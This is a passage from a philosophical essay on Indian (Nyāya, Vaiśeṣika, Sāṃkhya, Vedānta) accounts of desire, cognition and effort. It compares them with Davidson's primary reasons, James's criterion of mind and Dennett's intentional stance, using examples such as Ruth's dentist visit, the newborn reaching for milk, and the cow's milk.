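The word "greater" also needs a careful definition, because cooking is hot work and nobody would cook if any pain at all were an obstacle. One definition in the commentary excludes only pain beyond what unavoidably comes with the wanted result. Another excludes pain to which the person is strongly averse. The two definitions can give different results for the same action. The drill that saves Ruth's tooth causes only the pain that the treatment requires, so it passes the first test, but it may well fail the second.

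Viśvanātha has a matching rule for aversion. Cognising something as a means to pain causes aversion to it, unless one also cognises it as a means to something strongly wanted. He says this is why people have no aversion to cooking. By this rule, Ruth has no aversion to visiting the dentist as long as she strongly wants to keep her tooth, yet she feels sick on the morning of the appointment. He could say that she is averse only to the pain, but she thinks of cancelling the visit itself.

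### Acting at a particular time

Viśvanātha insists that the cognitions must concern the present. A boy who will become crown prince does not strive to do the job yet, because he does not see it as within his power now. A man who has eaten his fill does not eat more, because at that moment he does not cognise eating as a means to something he wants. A man with a disordered mind may take poison, because at that moment he thinks it will bring him no greater harm.

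A harder case is the believer who kills an enemy or sleeps with someone forbidden to him, although he holds that such acts lead to hell. He does not meet the third condition, so the theory implies that he will not act. Viśvanātha replies that intense passion conceals the cognition that the act leads to hell. Passion then both moves the man to act and affects what he has in mind. This reply works only if the thought of hell disappears. But some people seem to think about the regret they know will follow and act anyway. Viśvanātha would have to deny that they have this thought or say that the harm no longer seems to them greater than the benefit.

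The first condition raises a puzzle, because the agent must cognise a future act as within her power when it does not exist yet. Viśvanātha says that some recent authors replaced the condition with a comparison. On their account, a person notices that someone can cook if he wants rice, knows that cooking produces it and has the utensils. She sees that she is such a person and starts to cook. Viśvanātha objects that this fails for people who do something without a model. Someone who invents a new script has seen nobody write it, and a young person with a first sexual desire has no comparison to rely on. So he keeps the simpler condition that the agent cognises the act as within her own power.

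### What desire adds to cognition

If the right cognitions always produce a desire, the desire may be superfluous, because one could say that the cognitions produce the effort directly.

Nyāya authors can cite awareness as evidence of desire that is independent of behaviour, which the argument over Ruth's trip to the dentist required. One of Viśvanātha's verses describes the mind as the instrument by which people perceive happiness and other internal qualities, much as they perceive colour with the eye. A person can therefore notice a desire in herself whether or not she acts on it. The farmer who longs for rain makes no effort to produce it, so nobody could infer his longing from an attempt, but he knows he has it.

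The farmer's case does not quite prove that desire is distinct from cognition. A critic could say that the farmer is aware only of the thought that rain would be good for his crops. Answering the critic requires an example of two people who have the same thought about the benefit but different desires.

The sated person looks like such a case. Suppose she and a hungry friend are about to begin a long journey, and both know that a meal now would spare them hunger on the road, but only the friend wants to eat. Viśvanātha attributes this difference to cognition, because only the friend cognises the meal as a means to something wanted. But what he calls means-cognition relates the food to something the person wants, which takes more than the knowledge they share that food prevents hunger. Whether she can have this cognition therefore depends on what she already desires. If the sated woman doesn't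 now want to avoid hunger on the road, she lacks the means-cognition because she lacks the desire.

This is a problem for Viśvanātha's claim that cognising freedom from unhappiness is enough to make a person want it. The sated woman has cognised it, so she should want to be free of tomorrow's hunger and should have the means-cognition after all. He could reply that she is no longer thinking about tomorrow, or that the discomfort of eating more is an obstacle. If neither is true, her cognitions do not explain her lack of desire. Desire would then be more independent of cognition than he intended, which would strengthen the case for thick desire.

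Vātsyāyana traces attachment and antipathy to ignorance, which suggests that a person who saw things correctly would lose them. *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 2* explains that Jayanta agreed but still treated them as independent causes of action, because they feel different from ignorance. This difference is some evidence that they are distinct states, but it does not show that cognition alone could never move anyone to act.

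### What effort adds to desire

Wada (2013), in *Gangesa on the Meaning of Verbal Suffixes (3)*, uses thirst to illustrate the case for effort. Before drinking, a person must know that water removes thirst and that some is within reach, and must want to drink it. But people do not always act on this desire at once, for instance when there are dead insects in the water. Something else must therefore come between the desire and the drinking, namely effort.

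The thirsty person's delay on seeing the insects gives no reason to add a further stage after the desire to act. On Viśvanātha's scheme, seeing them is a cognition of harm, which stops her from forming the desire to drink *this* water, so she wants water but has no desire to act. A better example would be someone who has decided to drink, sees nothing wrong with the water, and still does not reach for the cup.

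Viśvanātha's fourth condition allows one kind of gap between the desire to act and effort. A man may have a settled desire to cook and know that he can, but not yet have found any rice. His desire to act has all its causes, but his effort still lacks one. Effort is also distinct from movement, because an accident or a locked door can thwart an effort someone has made, as in Freschi's example of people on their way to the ice-cream shop.

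Nyāya authors have a further reason to distinguish trying from moving, which depends on their view of the self. They hold that the self is present everywhere, so it cannot move from one place to another or push the body as a hand pushes a door. Its contribution to an action must therefore be a quality rather than a movement, and that quality is effort. A reader who does not believe in such a self cannot use this argument but can still accept the distinction.

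Nyāya authors also gave effort a role in grammar. Gaṅgeśa, a fourteenth-century Nyāya author, held that the verbal ending in a Sanskrit sentence such as "Caitra cooks" denotes effort, so the sentence describes Caitra as having an effort conducive to cooking. Mīmāṃsā authors thought the ending denoted a "productive operation", and the Grammarians thought it denoted the agent.

The Grammarians objected that cooking is not one action. Caitra carries the rice, washes it, puts it in a pot and lights the fire, and each of these takes its own effort. If "cooks" refers to a single effort, then between washing the rice and lighting the fire it would be correct to say both that he "cooked" and that he "will cook", because one effort has ended and the next has not begun. Limiting the verb to effort that is inseparable from the result rightly excludes buying the rice, but if only the last effort before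 the rice softens counts, Caitra isn't properly cooking for most of his time at the stove.

The dispute is about verbs, so it can't settle what happens in a person who is cooking. But the example shows that wanting and trying can be spread differently over time. Caitra may want his dinner the whole time he is cooking, while he makes one effort to lift the pot and another to light the fire. If he is interrupted, he can stop trying and still want it. Nyāya authors also recognise an effort that needs no desire, which keeps a person breathing during sleep.

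### God's desire and effort

Nyāya authors also attribute desire and effort to God. They argue for his existence by analogy with a pot, which is an effect and has a maker. According to Viśvanātha, the earth and sprouting plants are also effects, so they have a maker, and no human being could have made them. He considers the objection that these things have no maker because nothing with a body produced them.

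The potter, the clay, the wheel and the stick that turns it are all causes of the pot. The potter is its maker because he perceives the clay, wants to make a pot and makes the effort. If the argument is to establish a maker of the world and not merely some cause of it, God must have the same three states. Omniscience alone would not be enough, because God could know exactly how to make a world without wanting or trying to make one.

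In human beings, cognition, desire and effort come and go. Praśastapāda holds that voluntary effort arises when the self is in contact with the mind and has a desire or an aversion. Later Nyāya authors hold that God has no body or senses through which to acquire a new cognition, and Viśvanātha adds that he cannot have merit or demerit. If God's desire had a beginning, something would have to explain why he started to want a world. These authors therefore conclude that God's cognition, desire and effort are eternal.

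An eternal desire does not fit the rest of the theory very well. Nothing causes it, so it does not arise from a cognition of pleasure. Nor does God seem to need happiness or relief, which Viśvanātha calls the only ultimate results. Almost all that God's desire shares with human desire is its role between knowing how to make something and making the effort. A defender could say that this role still matters, because an omniscient God knows of many worlds he could make but does not, so his knowledge alone does not determine which one exists. Even so, this desire is close to desire in the thin sense, since the only evidence for it is the world it helps to explain.

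### Comparison with Davidson

The Nyāya explanation includes both parts of Davidson's primary reason. The desire for a result corresponds to the pro attitude, and the means-cognition corresponds roughly to the belief. But Davidson puts the two states side by side, whereas in Nyāya they are stages of a process that starts with a cognition. Davidson's account of a primary reason does not specify where the pro attitude comes from. A Nyāya author thinks that a belief may produce it without any earlier desire, a possibility Smith also allows.

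Pro attitudes are also a much broader category, since they can include a sense of duty. For Viśvanātha, Ruth's conviction that she ought to look after her teeth could not move her on its own. She would have to see the appointment as a means to something she wants, ultimately happiness or freedom from unhappiness. Prabhākara's followers disagreed, holding that knowing one has something to do can move a person by itself.

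The additional conditions make the Nyāya account better than Davidson's at explaining inaction. A man who wants the moon, and believes that holding it would please him, has a pro attitude and a belief about what would satisfy it. Davidson never claimed that such a pair is always enough for action, since he used it to explain actions already taken. On Viśvanātha's account, the man does not act because he does not think he can get the moon.

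Effort also helps with some of the deviant causal chains that are a problem for Davidson's account. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight, knows that loosening his hold would achieve this, and is so unnerved by the thought that his hand opens. A Nyāya author can say that no effort to let go came between the desire and the movement. This describes well what went wrong, but the same problem then arises between desire and effort. One can ask what it takes for a desire to produce an effort in the right way, and the Nyāya sequence includes no answer beyond the list of causes.

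Ruth's low spell is a harder test. If nothing appeals to her, not even keeping her teeth or avoiding pain, then she cannot cognise the appointment as a means to something she wants, and on Viśvanātha's conditions she should not book again. When she does, a Nyāya author has to say that she wanted something and failed to notice. Nyāya gives him some support, because it holds that we are aware of a desire only when the mind perceives it, and Vātsyāyana holds that the mind can be too occupied with one thing to notice another. But if Ruth looks carefully and still finds no desire, and he goes on attributing one to her only because she picked up the telephone, he is left with desire in the thin sense.

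## Behaviour as evidence of desire

When we see a woman walk to a well, we conclude that she wants water. Vātsyāyana treats this as an inference by analogy with ourselves, since we are aware of wanting things and acting to get them. But many things move without wanting anything, and in two debates in the Nyāya-sūtra an opponent uses this fact against the Nyāya view.

### The axe and the woodcutter

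In *Nyayasutras* 3.2.35, Gautama presents a materialist's argument. The materialist agrees that people act to get what they desire and hold back from what they are averse to. But he says the body, a compound of earth, water, fire and air, is what acts and holds back. He argues that if activity and inactivity are the signs of desire and aversion, then the body has desire and aversion, and it must have cognition as well.

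Gautama replies that the same signs occur in an axe. It swings and comes to rest, yet nobody supposes that it wants to cut wood. This example refutes the rule that whatever moves and stops has a desire. It also threatens Vātsyāyana's own inference from activity to desire, since the woman's walk may not show that she wants anything either.

Vātsyāyana's defence relies partly on a narrow sense of "activity", which covers purposeful action but not mere motion. This distinguishes the walk from the swing, but it makes activity hard to use as a sign of desire. An observer sees only that the woman's legs are moving. To know that she is walking to get water, he would already have to know what she wants.

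His more interesting answer is that the swing is a sign of the woodcutter's desire. He says that tools such as the axe and materials such as clay move because of a quality of something else, and he infers that the body does too. Praśastapāda argues similarly in *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali* that because we see an agent using tools such as the adze, there must also be someone who uses the ears and the other senses. A commentary in Jha's notes states the inference formally. Something else controls the body because the body is material, like a jar, and something else controls the mind because the mind is an instrument, like an axe.

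The argument is weak here because calling the mind or the body an instrument already assumes that it has a user, and the materialist claims that a living body, unlike an axe, doesn't need one. He can add that we have all seen woodcutters apart from their axes, but nobody has seen the user of a body apart from the body. A Nyāya author could reply that a corpse, like an axe on the ground, doesn't move. But a corpse differs from a living body in many physical ways, and the materialist will say that these are enough to explain why it is still.

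The materialist also tries defining activity as the special motion by which particles gather and rearrange themselves in the bodies of insects, animals and people, a motion that stones lack. In that case the particles themselves would have desires. Vātsyāyana answers that the particles of clay in a jar have also come together, yet they have no desires. At 3.2.37 Gautama adds the more general point that when a quality belongs to a kind of matter, it is present wherever that matter is. Everything made of earth, for example, has weight and falls. If desire were a quality of earth, everything made of earth would show its effects, but only the earthen things that a conscious being operates do so.

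This is a good argument against the view that particles have desires. But like Vātsyāyana's objection about a crowd of knowers, it doesn't refute the materialist view that desire belongs to the arrangement of the particles.

Vātsyāyana has to explain the growth and rearrangement of particles in the body as well as its walking and reaching. He attributes the growth and rearrangement to merit and demerit, which past deeds leave in the self. Like effort, he says, merit and demerit set matter moving for the person's purposes. But nobody wants or tries to rearrange these particles. So in his own system, though he doesn't remark on it, some movements in a living body serve the person's ends without being signs of any present desire, and an observer needs some way to tell which ones they are.

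### The newborn and the magnet

The other debate belongs to a series of arguments that the self is eternal. Newborn babies smile and cry, so they feel joy, fear and sorrow, although nothing in their short lives has given them cause. An opponent suggests that these changes are like the opening and closing of a lotus. Gautama replies that the lotus doesn't open for no reason either, since heat, cold and the rains produce such changes in plants, and the infant's joy must have a cause of its own. He then turns to milk. With Vātsyāyana's commentary, the argument at 3.1.21 goes like this:

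1. A newborn moves its hands and mouth towards its mother's breast.
2. It therefore desires milk.
3. In all the people we know, hunger leads to a desire for food because they remember earlier meals.
4. A newborn has had no earlier meals in this life.
5. It must therefore have had them in a previous life, and its self must have survived the death of that body.

At 3.1.22 the opponent points out that iron moves to a magnet without any practice. In Jha's translation he allows that the child desires milk, and denies only the third step, that the desire has to come from experience. But iron doesn't desire anything, so if the infant's reaching is really like the movement of the iron, the second step, from reaching to desire, fails too.

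Gautama and Vātsyāyana reply that the iron's movement must have a cause, because otherwise stones would move to magnets too, and they don't. We can't see this cause and know of it only through its effect, but we can tell that it has the same limits as the effect, because only iron moves in this way and only towards a magnet. The infant's reaching is limited too, so it must also have a specific cause, which we can identify from our own experience. Jha's version gives the example of sugar, which we want when we see it because we remember that it was sweet.

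The dilemma rules out chance, but it doesn't show that memory causes the infant's movement, and the example of the magnet makes that harder to show. One commentator explains the iron's movement by its contact with imperceptible rays of light from the magnet. If the cause lay in the iron alone, he says, every piece of iron in the world would be constantly moving towards the magnet buried under the sea. His physics is wrong, but he has explained a movement towards one particular thing without mentioning memory or desire. The opponent can hope to do the same for the infant.

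A note about elephants raises a further problem. If a newborn's longings come from memory, a human self reborn as an elephant should long for human food. The commentator replies that the longings depend on the current body, and that the calf draws on its experience in some remote past life as an elephant. But if the body determines which longings appear, memory has little left to explain, since an elephant's body could itself dispose it to want what elephants eat. We would expect natural selection to produce such bodies, because infants with no tendency to suck would rarely have survived to have children.

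The memory also doesn't explain how anyone first came to want milk. The earlier life, too, began with a newborn that reached for the breast before it had tasted anything. Vātsyāyana accepts this and says that the self's connection with bodies and longings has no beginning.

So the inference to a past life fails, but the inference to a desire might still be sound, because the desire could be innate. Nyāya philosophers can't easily say this, because they hold that desire comes from cognition, and that anyone who desires milk for the sake of relief must cognise it as a means to relief. Without a memory, it is hard to see where a newborn could get this cognition. Someone who rejects the past life must therefore either deny that the newborn wants milk or accept that at least one desire can arise before the person knows what its object is good for.

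### Romeo and the iron filings

Neither side in the debate considers what happens when something gets in the way. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, the American psychologist William James (1918) made this the main difference between iron filings and a lover. Filings fly to a magnet, and someone might poetically call this love. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it for ever and never go round its edge. Romeo also goes to Juliet as directly as he can, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or looks for another way. He changes his path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it leads to the magnet.

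In a second pair of cases, James compares air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles blown into the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. If an upside-down jar full of water is in their way, they collect inside it, under its base, and stay there. A frog under the jar also swims upwards at first, because it needs to breathe. When it meets the glass, it explores, swims back down, and comes out under the rim.

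The frog's downward swim matters more than the variety of its routes. A river also reaches the sea by many routes and flows round boulders, but we can explain this without saying that it is trying to get there, because the water runs downhill at every point. The frog moves away from the air in order to reach it, which the goal "get to the air" predicts and a rule such as "go up" does not.

James's criterion of mind is the pursuit of future ends together with a choice of means. This gives an observer of the woman at the well the test he lacked. He doesn't have to know in advance that she is walking to get water. He can shut the gate and see whether she goes round, or send a friend with a full jug and see whether she stops.

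The criterion can also seem too generous. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, its right foot wipes the acid off. If he has amputated that foot, the frog will often use its left one. James reports that the physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord. If the acid merely triggered a movement of the right leg, they argued, the stump would wave about and the left leg would do nothing. Another physiologist, Goltz, removed the cerebral hemispheres from frogs and found that many of them could still escape from under the glass.

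James quotes these arguments to illustrate the criterion, without endorsing their conclusions. When he describes the wiping again a few pages later, the stump moves uselessly, there is a pause "as if for deliberation", and then the other foot goes quickly to the spot. He adds, however, that such movements are almost as regular as those of a jumping-jack on a string. He has reason to be careful, because a mechanism that moved the right leg first, and the left leg if the irritation continued, would do all that the frog does. The frog has only two ways to wipe its knee, whereas Romeo can climb the wall, bribe a servant or send a letter, and it would take a very long list of triggers to cover everything he might try.

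Creatures can therefore pass the test to different degrees. Passing is evidence that something in the creature keeps the end fixed while the means change, which is desire in the thin sense. It doesn't establish whether that something is a distinct state like the one we notice in ourselves. James warns that an observer who can't perceive another creature's consciousness may be unable to tell automatic acts from voluntary ones.

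### Predicting a thing by its desires

Suppose we ask only what we gain by talking of desires, and not what goes on inside. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) starts from prediction and distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we rely on what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook takes this stance when he predicts what will happen to a pot if he leaves it on the burner too long. From the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what it is for. Almost anyone can look at an alarm clock and say when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if somebody has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, and we then have to go back to physics.

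To predict something's behaviour from Dennett's *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Normally we assume that it believes the truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn. False beliefs need a special explanation, for example that a traveller believes there is a lake ahead because she seems to see one. We attribute basic desires for such things as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, along with a desire for whatever the agent thinks is the best means to these. Viśvanātha's means-cognition plays a similar role, but he regards it as a cause within the agent, whereas Dennett is telling an observer how to predict behaviour.

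Attributing a desire can narrow a prediction considerably even when it doesn't make the prediction exact. A chess player usually has a great many legal moves, but only about half a dozen are worth considering, and someone who assumes that she wants to win can ignore the rest. The strategy works on most mammals, and Dennett extends it to clams, which keep their shells shut until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and even to lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

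If lightning counts as having desires, perhaps everything does. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But we already knew it would stay put, and we invented the belief and the desire to match. The intentional stance adds no predictive power here, so we have no reason to adopt it. Later researchers have tried to measure such gains in predictive power.

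The thermostat is a less trivial case. We can say that it turns the boiler off because it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants. Dennett allows it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but he points out that the same mechanism, connected to a water tank, would control the water level instead, without detecting the difference. Its states concern a boiler only because someone has attached it to one. We could add an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear, and enough geography to conclude that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, the device as it stands could do fewer other jobs, and it makes more sense to say that its beliefs are about heat and about this room. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which a simple thermostat becomes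 a system that really represents the world.

A natural objection is that desires then exist only for observers who need them to understand behaviour. An engineer can understand a thermostat without attributing desires to it. Dennett considers a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, about Martians so clever that they can predict everything we do from physics alone. They would have no more need to attribute beliefs and desires to us than an engineer has to attribute them to a thermostat, which raises the question of whether we would have any from their point of view.

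Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Someone who doesn't know this has missed a pattern in the world, however well they understand physics. In another example, Mrs Gardner's husband telephones to say he is bringing his boss home, and she asks him to pick up some wine. An ordinary listener predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate what happens at every junction on the way, including one where the car brakes just in time to avoid a collision. The listener's success without these calculations looks like magic to him.

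We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. Dennett concludes that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable from that stance, and he treats desires similarly.

### The three cases again

Dennett's point about the lectern also applies to an axe in a shed, since attributing a desire to it doesn't help us predict what it will do. An axe in use is a slightly better candidate, because we can predict its next stroke by saying that it wants to split the log. But if we say that the woodcutter wants firewood, we can also predict that he will fetch another axe when this one breaks and stop when the pile is big enough. An observer who takes the intentional stance therefore agrees with Vātsyāyana that the desire is the woodcutter's, without needing the principle that an instrument's motion comes from a quality of its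 user.

That principle fits the thermostat less well. The axe stops when the woodcutter stops swinging it, but the thermostat keeps switching the boiler on and off while its owner is asleep or abroad, and no effort of hers moves the switch. Vātsyāyana could trace its movements to the people who made and set it, as one traces a jar to the potter, but the movements would then depend on the user in a weaker sense. The user's desire explains why the thermostat has its goal, but the thermostat's own states produce each movement.

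If we suppose that iron filings want to reach a magnet, we correctly predict that they will move towards it. But we also predict that they will go round the edge of James's card when it is put in the way, and they do not. Magnetism predicts both results, so an observer who relied on the intentional stance here would make mistakes that he could have avoided.

The newborn is the hardest of the three cases. If we say that it wants milk, even a parent who knows no physiology can predict that it will turn towards the breast, suck, cry if someone takes the breast away, and settle when it is full. Yet a short list of reflexes might predict the same things. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unite episodes that nothing simpler would unite. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles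 and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. It gets food this way, but one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we don't need to mention wanting food. Another animal gets food in many different ways after many different stimuli, and the only thing these episodes have in common is that each movement was of a kind likely to bring it food in the circumstances. We can then predict that it "will go after that rabbit somehow", which no list of its separate reactions would tell us.

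Bennett allows that the animal may mistakenly move where there is no food, provided that the situation sufficiently resembles ones where there is. A newborn that turns its mouth towards a finger on its cheek could therefore still be looking for milk. But if a touch on the cheek always makes it turn, and a touch on the lips always makes it suck, two simple rules account for its behaviour and "it wants milk" adds nothing. Some months later the same child may crawl round a chair to reach a bottle, or pull at its father's sleeve until he fetches it. A list of rules covering all such behaviour would be hopelessly long, so desire is the best explanation. On this view, Vātsyāyana was too quick to find a desire in a child's first movements, but his opponent's comparison of the child with iron fails once the child is some months older.

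Bennett thinks thermostats fail his condition, and that Dennett should say so outright instead of "skidding down to where the thermostats are". This seems right. In Dennett's original essay, the main difference between the simple thermostat and the lectern is that people who don't understand the thermostat's wiring find it convenient to describe it in terms of desires. Bennett's rule gives a reason to exclude the simple thermostat that doesn't depend on how much the observer knows, while still admitting the improved version that can buy its own fuel.

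### An inner cause or a pattern

Vātsyāyana and Dennett can agree in nearly every case about whether someone has a desire and still disagree about what having one consists in. For Vātsyāyana, the woman's walk is evidence of a quality of her self that existed before the walk and helped to produce it. He knows what such a quality is like because he has noticed it in himself. For Dennett, a claim about the woman's desire is true if it belongs to the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour, and no further fact about her could make it false.

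Dennett doesn't deny that there are inner causes, and he expects some version of the theory that brains use an inner language to turn out to be correct. But he treats this as a second discovery, for which the evidence is much weaker. He says it is already beyond doubt that people act in patterns we can describe by their desires, while it is a plausible guess that a matching pattern of separate states in the brain produces this behaviour. A Nyāya author infers the inner state first and explains the behaviour by it, whereas Dennett starts with the pattern in the behaviour and only then looks for inner states that help to regulate it.

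The argument from one's own case generalises from a single example, which is an obvious weakness. A worse one is that even in my own case, a movement that suits my purposes may come with or without a desire I can notice. When a cinder gets into my eye, the lids close and tears wash it out, which is just what I would want, but I don't do it because I want it. James mentions people who button their clothes, play the piano or even say their prayers while thinking about something else. They once did these things deliberately and now do them from habit. So when I see somebody else button a coat, I can't tell by analogy with my own case whether he has a desire he can notice.

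Vātsyāyana could restrict the inference to flexible behaviour. If the button comes off and the woman looks for a pin, he might say, she is no longer acting from mere habit, and when we search in that way ourselves, we usually have a desire. This inference is more reasonable, and most people probably rely on something like it. But it does not show that the desire is distinct from her knowledge that it is cold and that a pin would help.

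The intentional stance avoids this difficulty, but only by requiring less. Ruth has two reasons for going to the dentist, her tooth and her umbrella. Davidson and a Nyāya author can both say that only her concern for the tooth moved her. Dennett can look at what she would have done if someone had returned the umbrella, and at what she says when a friend asks why she went. But suppose either reason would have been enough to get her there, and nothing she does or says favours one over the other. Dennett allows that two interpretations of a person may be about equally good and better than any other, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. He would have to consider saying this about Ruth. Anyone sure that she had just one reason in mind as she walked in will think he has left something out.

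A related worry is whether desire, on this view, can explain behaviour. If we say that a man climbed the wall because he wanted to see Juliet, we seem to be naming something that made him climb. But if his wanting is only the pattern in what he does and would do, the climb is part of that pattern, and it isn't clear how the pattern can have produced it. Dennett admits that his account doesn't explain how the machinery works. He says that evolution has designed people to want what they ought to want, and calls this answer true but "strikingly uninformative". His account therefore supports the interpretive reading of the thesis that goal-directed behaviour involves desire, and leaves the causal reading open.

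Bennett thinks we should attribute desires to an animal according to how it would behave in various surroundings, not how it came to behave that way. He reports that Dennett later argued that we can identify an animal's desires only with the help of facts about what evolution selected it to do, much as we identify a machine's "desires" from what its owners want it for. Bennett objects that people attributed desires to animals for centuries before anyone had thought of natural selection. Selection can explain why newborns suck, and so why sucking serves an end, even if their movements are as fixed as those of the filings. To find out whether a newborn is pursuing milk, we have to see what it does when the usual movement fails.

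## Purposeful processes without desire

A sleeping woman breathes, a cow gives milk, and a rat presses a lever that used to bring it food. Each process has a use, but it's hard to find a desire for the useful result in any of them. If they are goal-directed, they are apparent counterexamples to the thesis that all goal-directed behaviour involves desire. A defender of the thesis can answer that it concerns only behaviour that pursues an end, and that breathing, milk and habits merely serve one, as the kidneys do when they retain water. This answer works only if we can tell that a process merely serves an end without first asking whether it involves a desire.

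### Breathing during sleep

In *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali*, Praśastapāda distinguishes voluntary effort from effort that comes merely from being alive. This life-sustaining effort keeps a person breathing while she sleeps, and when she wakes, it brings her mind back into contact with her senses. Vaiśeṣika authors hold that the mind is a tiny inner instrument that must be in contact with a person's eyes or ears for her to see or hear. A wish to see or hear can't restore that contact after deep sleep, because the sleeper isn't yet aware of anything.

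Śrīdhara, who wrote a commentary on Praśastapāda in the tenth century, argues by elimination. Breathing in and out are actions, so an effort causes them. A sleeper has no desire or aversion that could produce this effort, so it must come from living itself. By "living" he means the contact of an embodied self with its mind, which the self's past deeds bring about. He argues by analogy that an effort must also cause the mind's contact with a sense organ at the moment of waking, since an effort causes the same kind of contact when a person is awake.

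The first step of Śrīdhara's argument is the weak one, because calling breathing an action doesn't show that it is like walking and not like falling. In this system any movement is an action, and a stone falls without making an effort. Kaṇāda, the founder of the school, seems to disagree with Śrīdhara. Sūtra 5.1.13, in *Vaisheshika-sutra with Commentary*, states that a sleeper moves "in the absence of volition", where "volition" translates a Sanskrit word for effort. Śaṅkara Miśra, a fifteenth-century commentator, applies the sūtra to movements that air causes in someone who has fainted. The two authors could be reconciled if Kaṇāda meant only voluntary effort.

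A better reason to class breathing with walking is that a sleeper breathes harder when the air is stale, and will probably turn her head if a blanket slips over her face. This makes her more like James's frog, which swam down to get out from under the glass, than like his bubbles.

According to Goswami, Praśastapāda recognises two kinds of effort, and Viśvanātha recognises three because he separates the effort to obtain things from the effort to avoid them. Viśvanātha adds that life-sustaining effort is always imperceptible, even to the person it keeps alive. Nyāya authors can cite awareness as evidence that desire is a distinct state, but they can only infer life-sustaining effort from the breathing it explains.

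Śrīdhara's claim that the sleeper has no desire also needs support. He holds that a heavy body stays upright because of an effort that comes from desire, but people rarely notice a desire not to fall over when they are standing. If he accepts an unnoticed desire there, he can't deny the sleeper one merely because she doesn't notice it. He can reply that desire comes from cognition and that a person in deep sleep has no cognitions. A child who holds her breath in a temper provides evidence that doesn't depend on his system. She wants not to breathe but soon breathes anyway, so even when we are awake, breathing doesn't depend on our wanting to breathe.

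The sleeper's breathing serves the end of keeping her alive, though she has no thick desire for air. It is less clear whether she pursues air. If we say that she does, because she turns her head to get it, then some state of hers directs her towards it, and that state is a desire in the thin sense. But Praśastapāda calls this state an effort, and he introduced it to explain what happens without desire. The thesis that goal-directed behaviour requires desire would then be true of the sleeper only because we had widened "desire" to include this effort.

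### Milk for the calf

In verse 57 of the Sāṃkhya-kārikā, Īśvarakṛṣṇa writes that nature acts to release the spirit just as milk, which knows nothing, flows to nourish the calf. He needs an example like this because his system has no god to direct nature, and its spirits do nothing.

Śaṅkara rejects the comparison in his commentary on Brahma-sūtra 2.2.3, which Thibaut translates in *Brahma Sutras (Shankaracharya)*. The Sāṃkhya argument presented there adds the example of water flowing for the benefit of mankind. In one of his answers, Śaṅkara points out that both sides agree that things without intelligence, such as chariots, don't move by themselves. He infers that something intelligent directs milk and water too, and says the Upaniṣads confirm this when they speak of a being who lives in the water and rules it from within. He adds that his opponent can't use milk and water as exceptions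 to the rule, since they are among the things to which Śaṅkara is applying it.

This last move protects the rule but doesn't support it. While the two sides are still arguing about milk, it can't count as evidence for either of them, so apart from scripture Śaṅkara has only the example of chariots. A Sāṃkhya author can reply that a chariot needs a driver because people built it to need one, so we can't infer anything from it about how milk flows. Śaṅkara also has to deal with an earlier sūtra, 2.1.24, in which the Vedānta side cites milk that turns sour without outside help. He says that this example used ordinary experience only to show that a thing can change without an external instrument, and that according to scripture every effect still depends on God. In that case ordinary experience favours his opponent, and he has to rely on scripture. Rāmānuja, a later Vedānta philosopher, relies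 on scripture more openly. In his commentary on the same passage of the Brahma-sūtras, he answers the Sāṃkhya argument without mentioning the cow's desire.

Śaṅkara's more interesting answer is that the cow, an intelligent being who loves her calf, makes her milk flow because she wishes to. The calf also draws it out by sucking. So a desire makes the milk flow, much as the woodcutter's desire moves the axe. The flow of water also depends on something outside the water, namely the slope of the ground.

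Cows, however, also give milk when their calves are dead. A note in *Brahma Sutras (Nimbarka commentary)*, another Vedānta reading of the sūtra, explains that such a cow still remembers her calf, or loves her master and wants to do him good. Some cows may have these motives, but if either can stand in for love of a live calf, it's hard to imagine a cow whose milk would count against the theory. The explanation is also circular, since the note attributes a wish to the cow because she gives milk and then uses that wish to explain why she gives it.

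A Sāṃkhya defender can also distinguish releasing milk from producing it. Śaṅkara is partly right about release, because a cow's milk can start flowing when she sees her calf and stop when she is frightened. But she can't produce milk just by wanting to. A heifer that has never been pregnant has no milk to give, even if she is fond of another cow's calf, and a cow in milk keeps producing it while she sleeps.

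One of Śaṅkara's own examples helps the defender. In his commentary on *Vedanta Sutras* 2.2.5, he answers the suggestion that grass turns into milk by its own nature. Grass becomes milk only when a cow or some other female animal eats it, not when it is left uneaten or eaten by a bull, so he concludes that the change needs a special cause. But a bull is as conscious as a cow, so the cause is something about the cow's body, and in Sāṃkhya bodies belong to nature. Śaṅkara also observes that people who want more milk feed their cows more. But the cows would also give more milk if a farmer left the feed store open by accident, so the increase doesn't depend on anyone wanting it.

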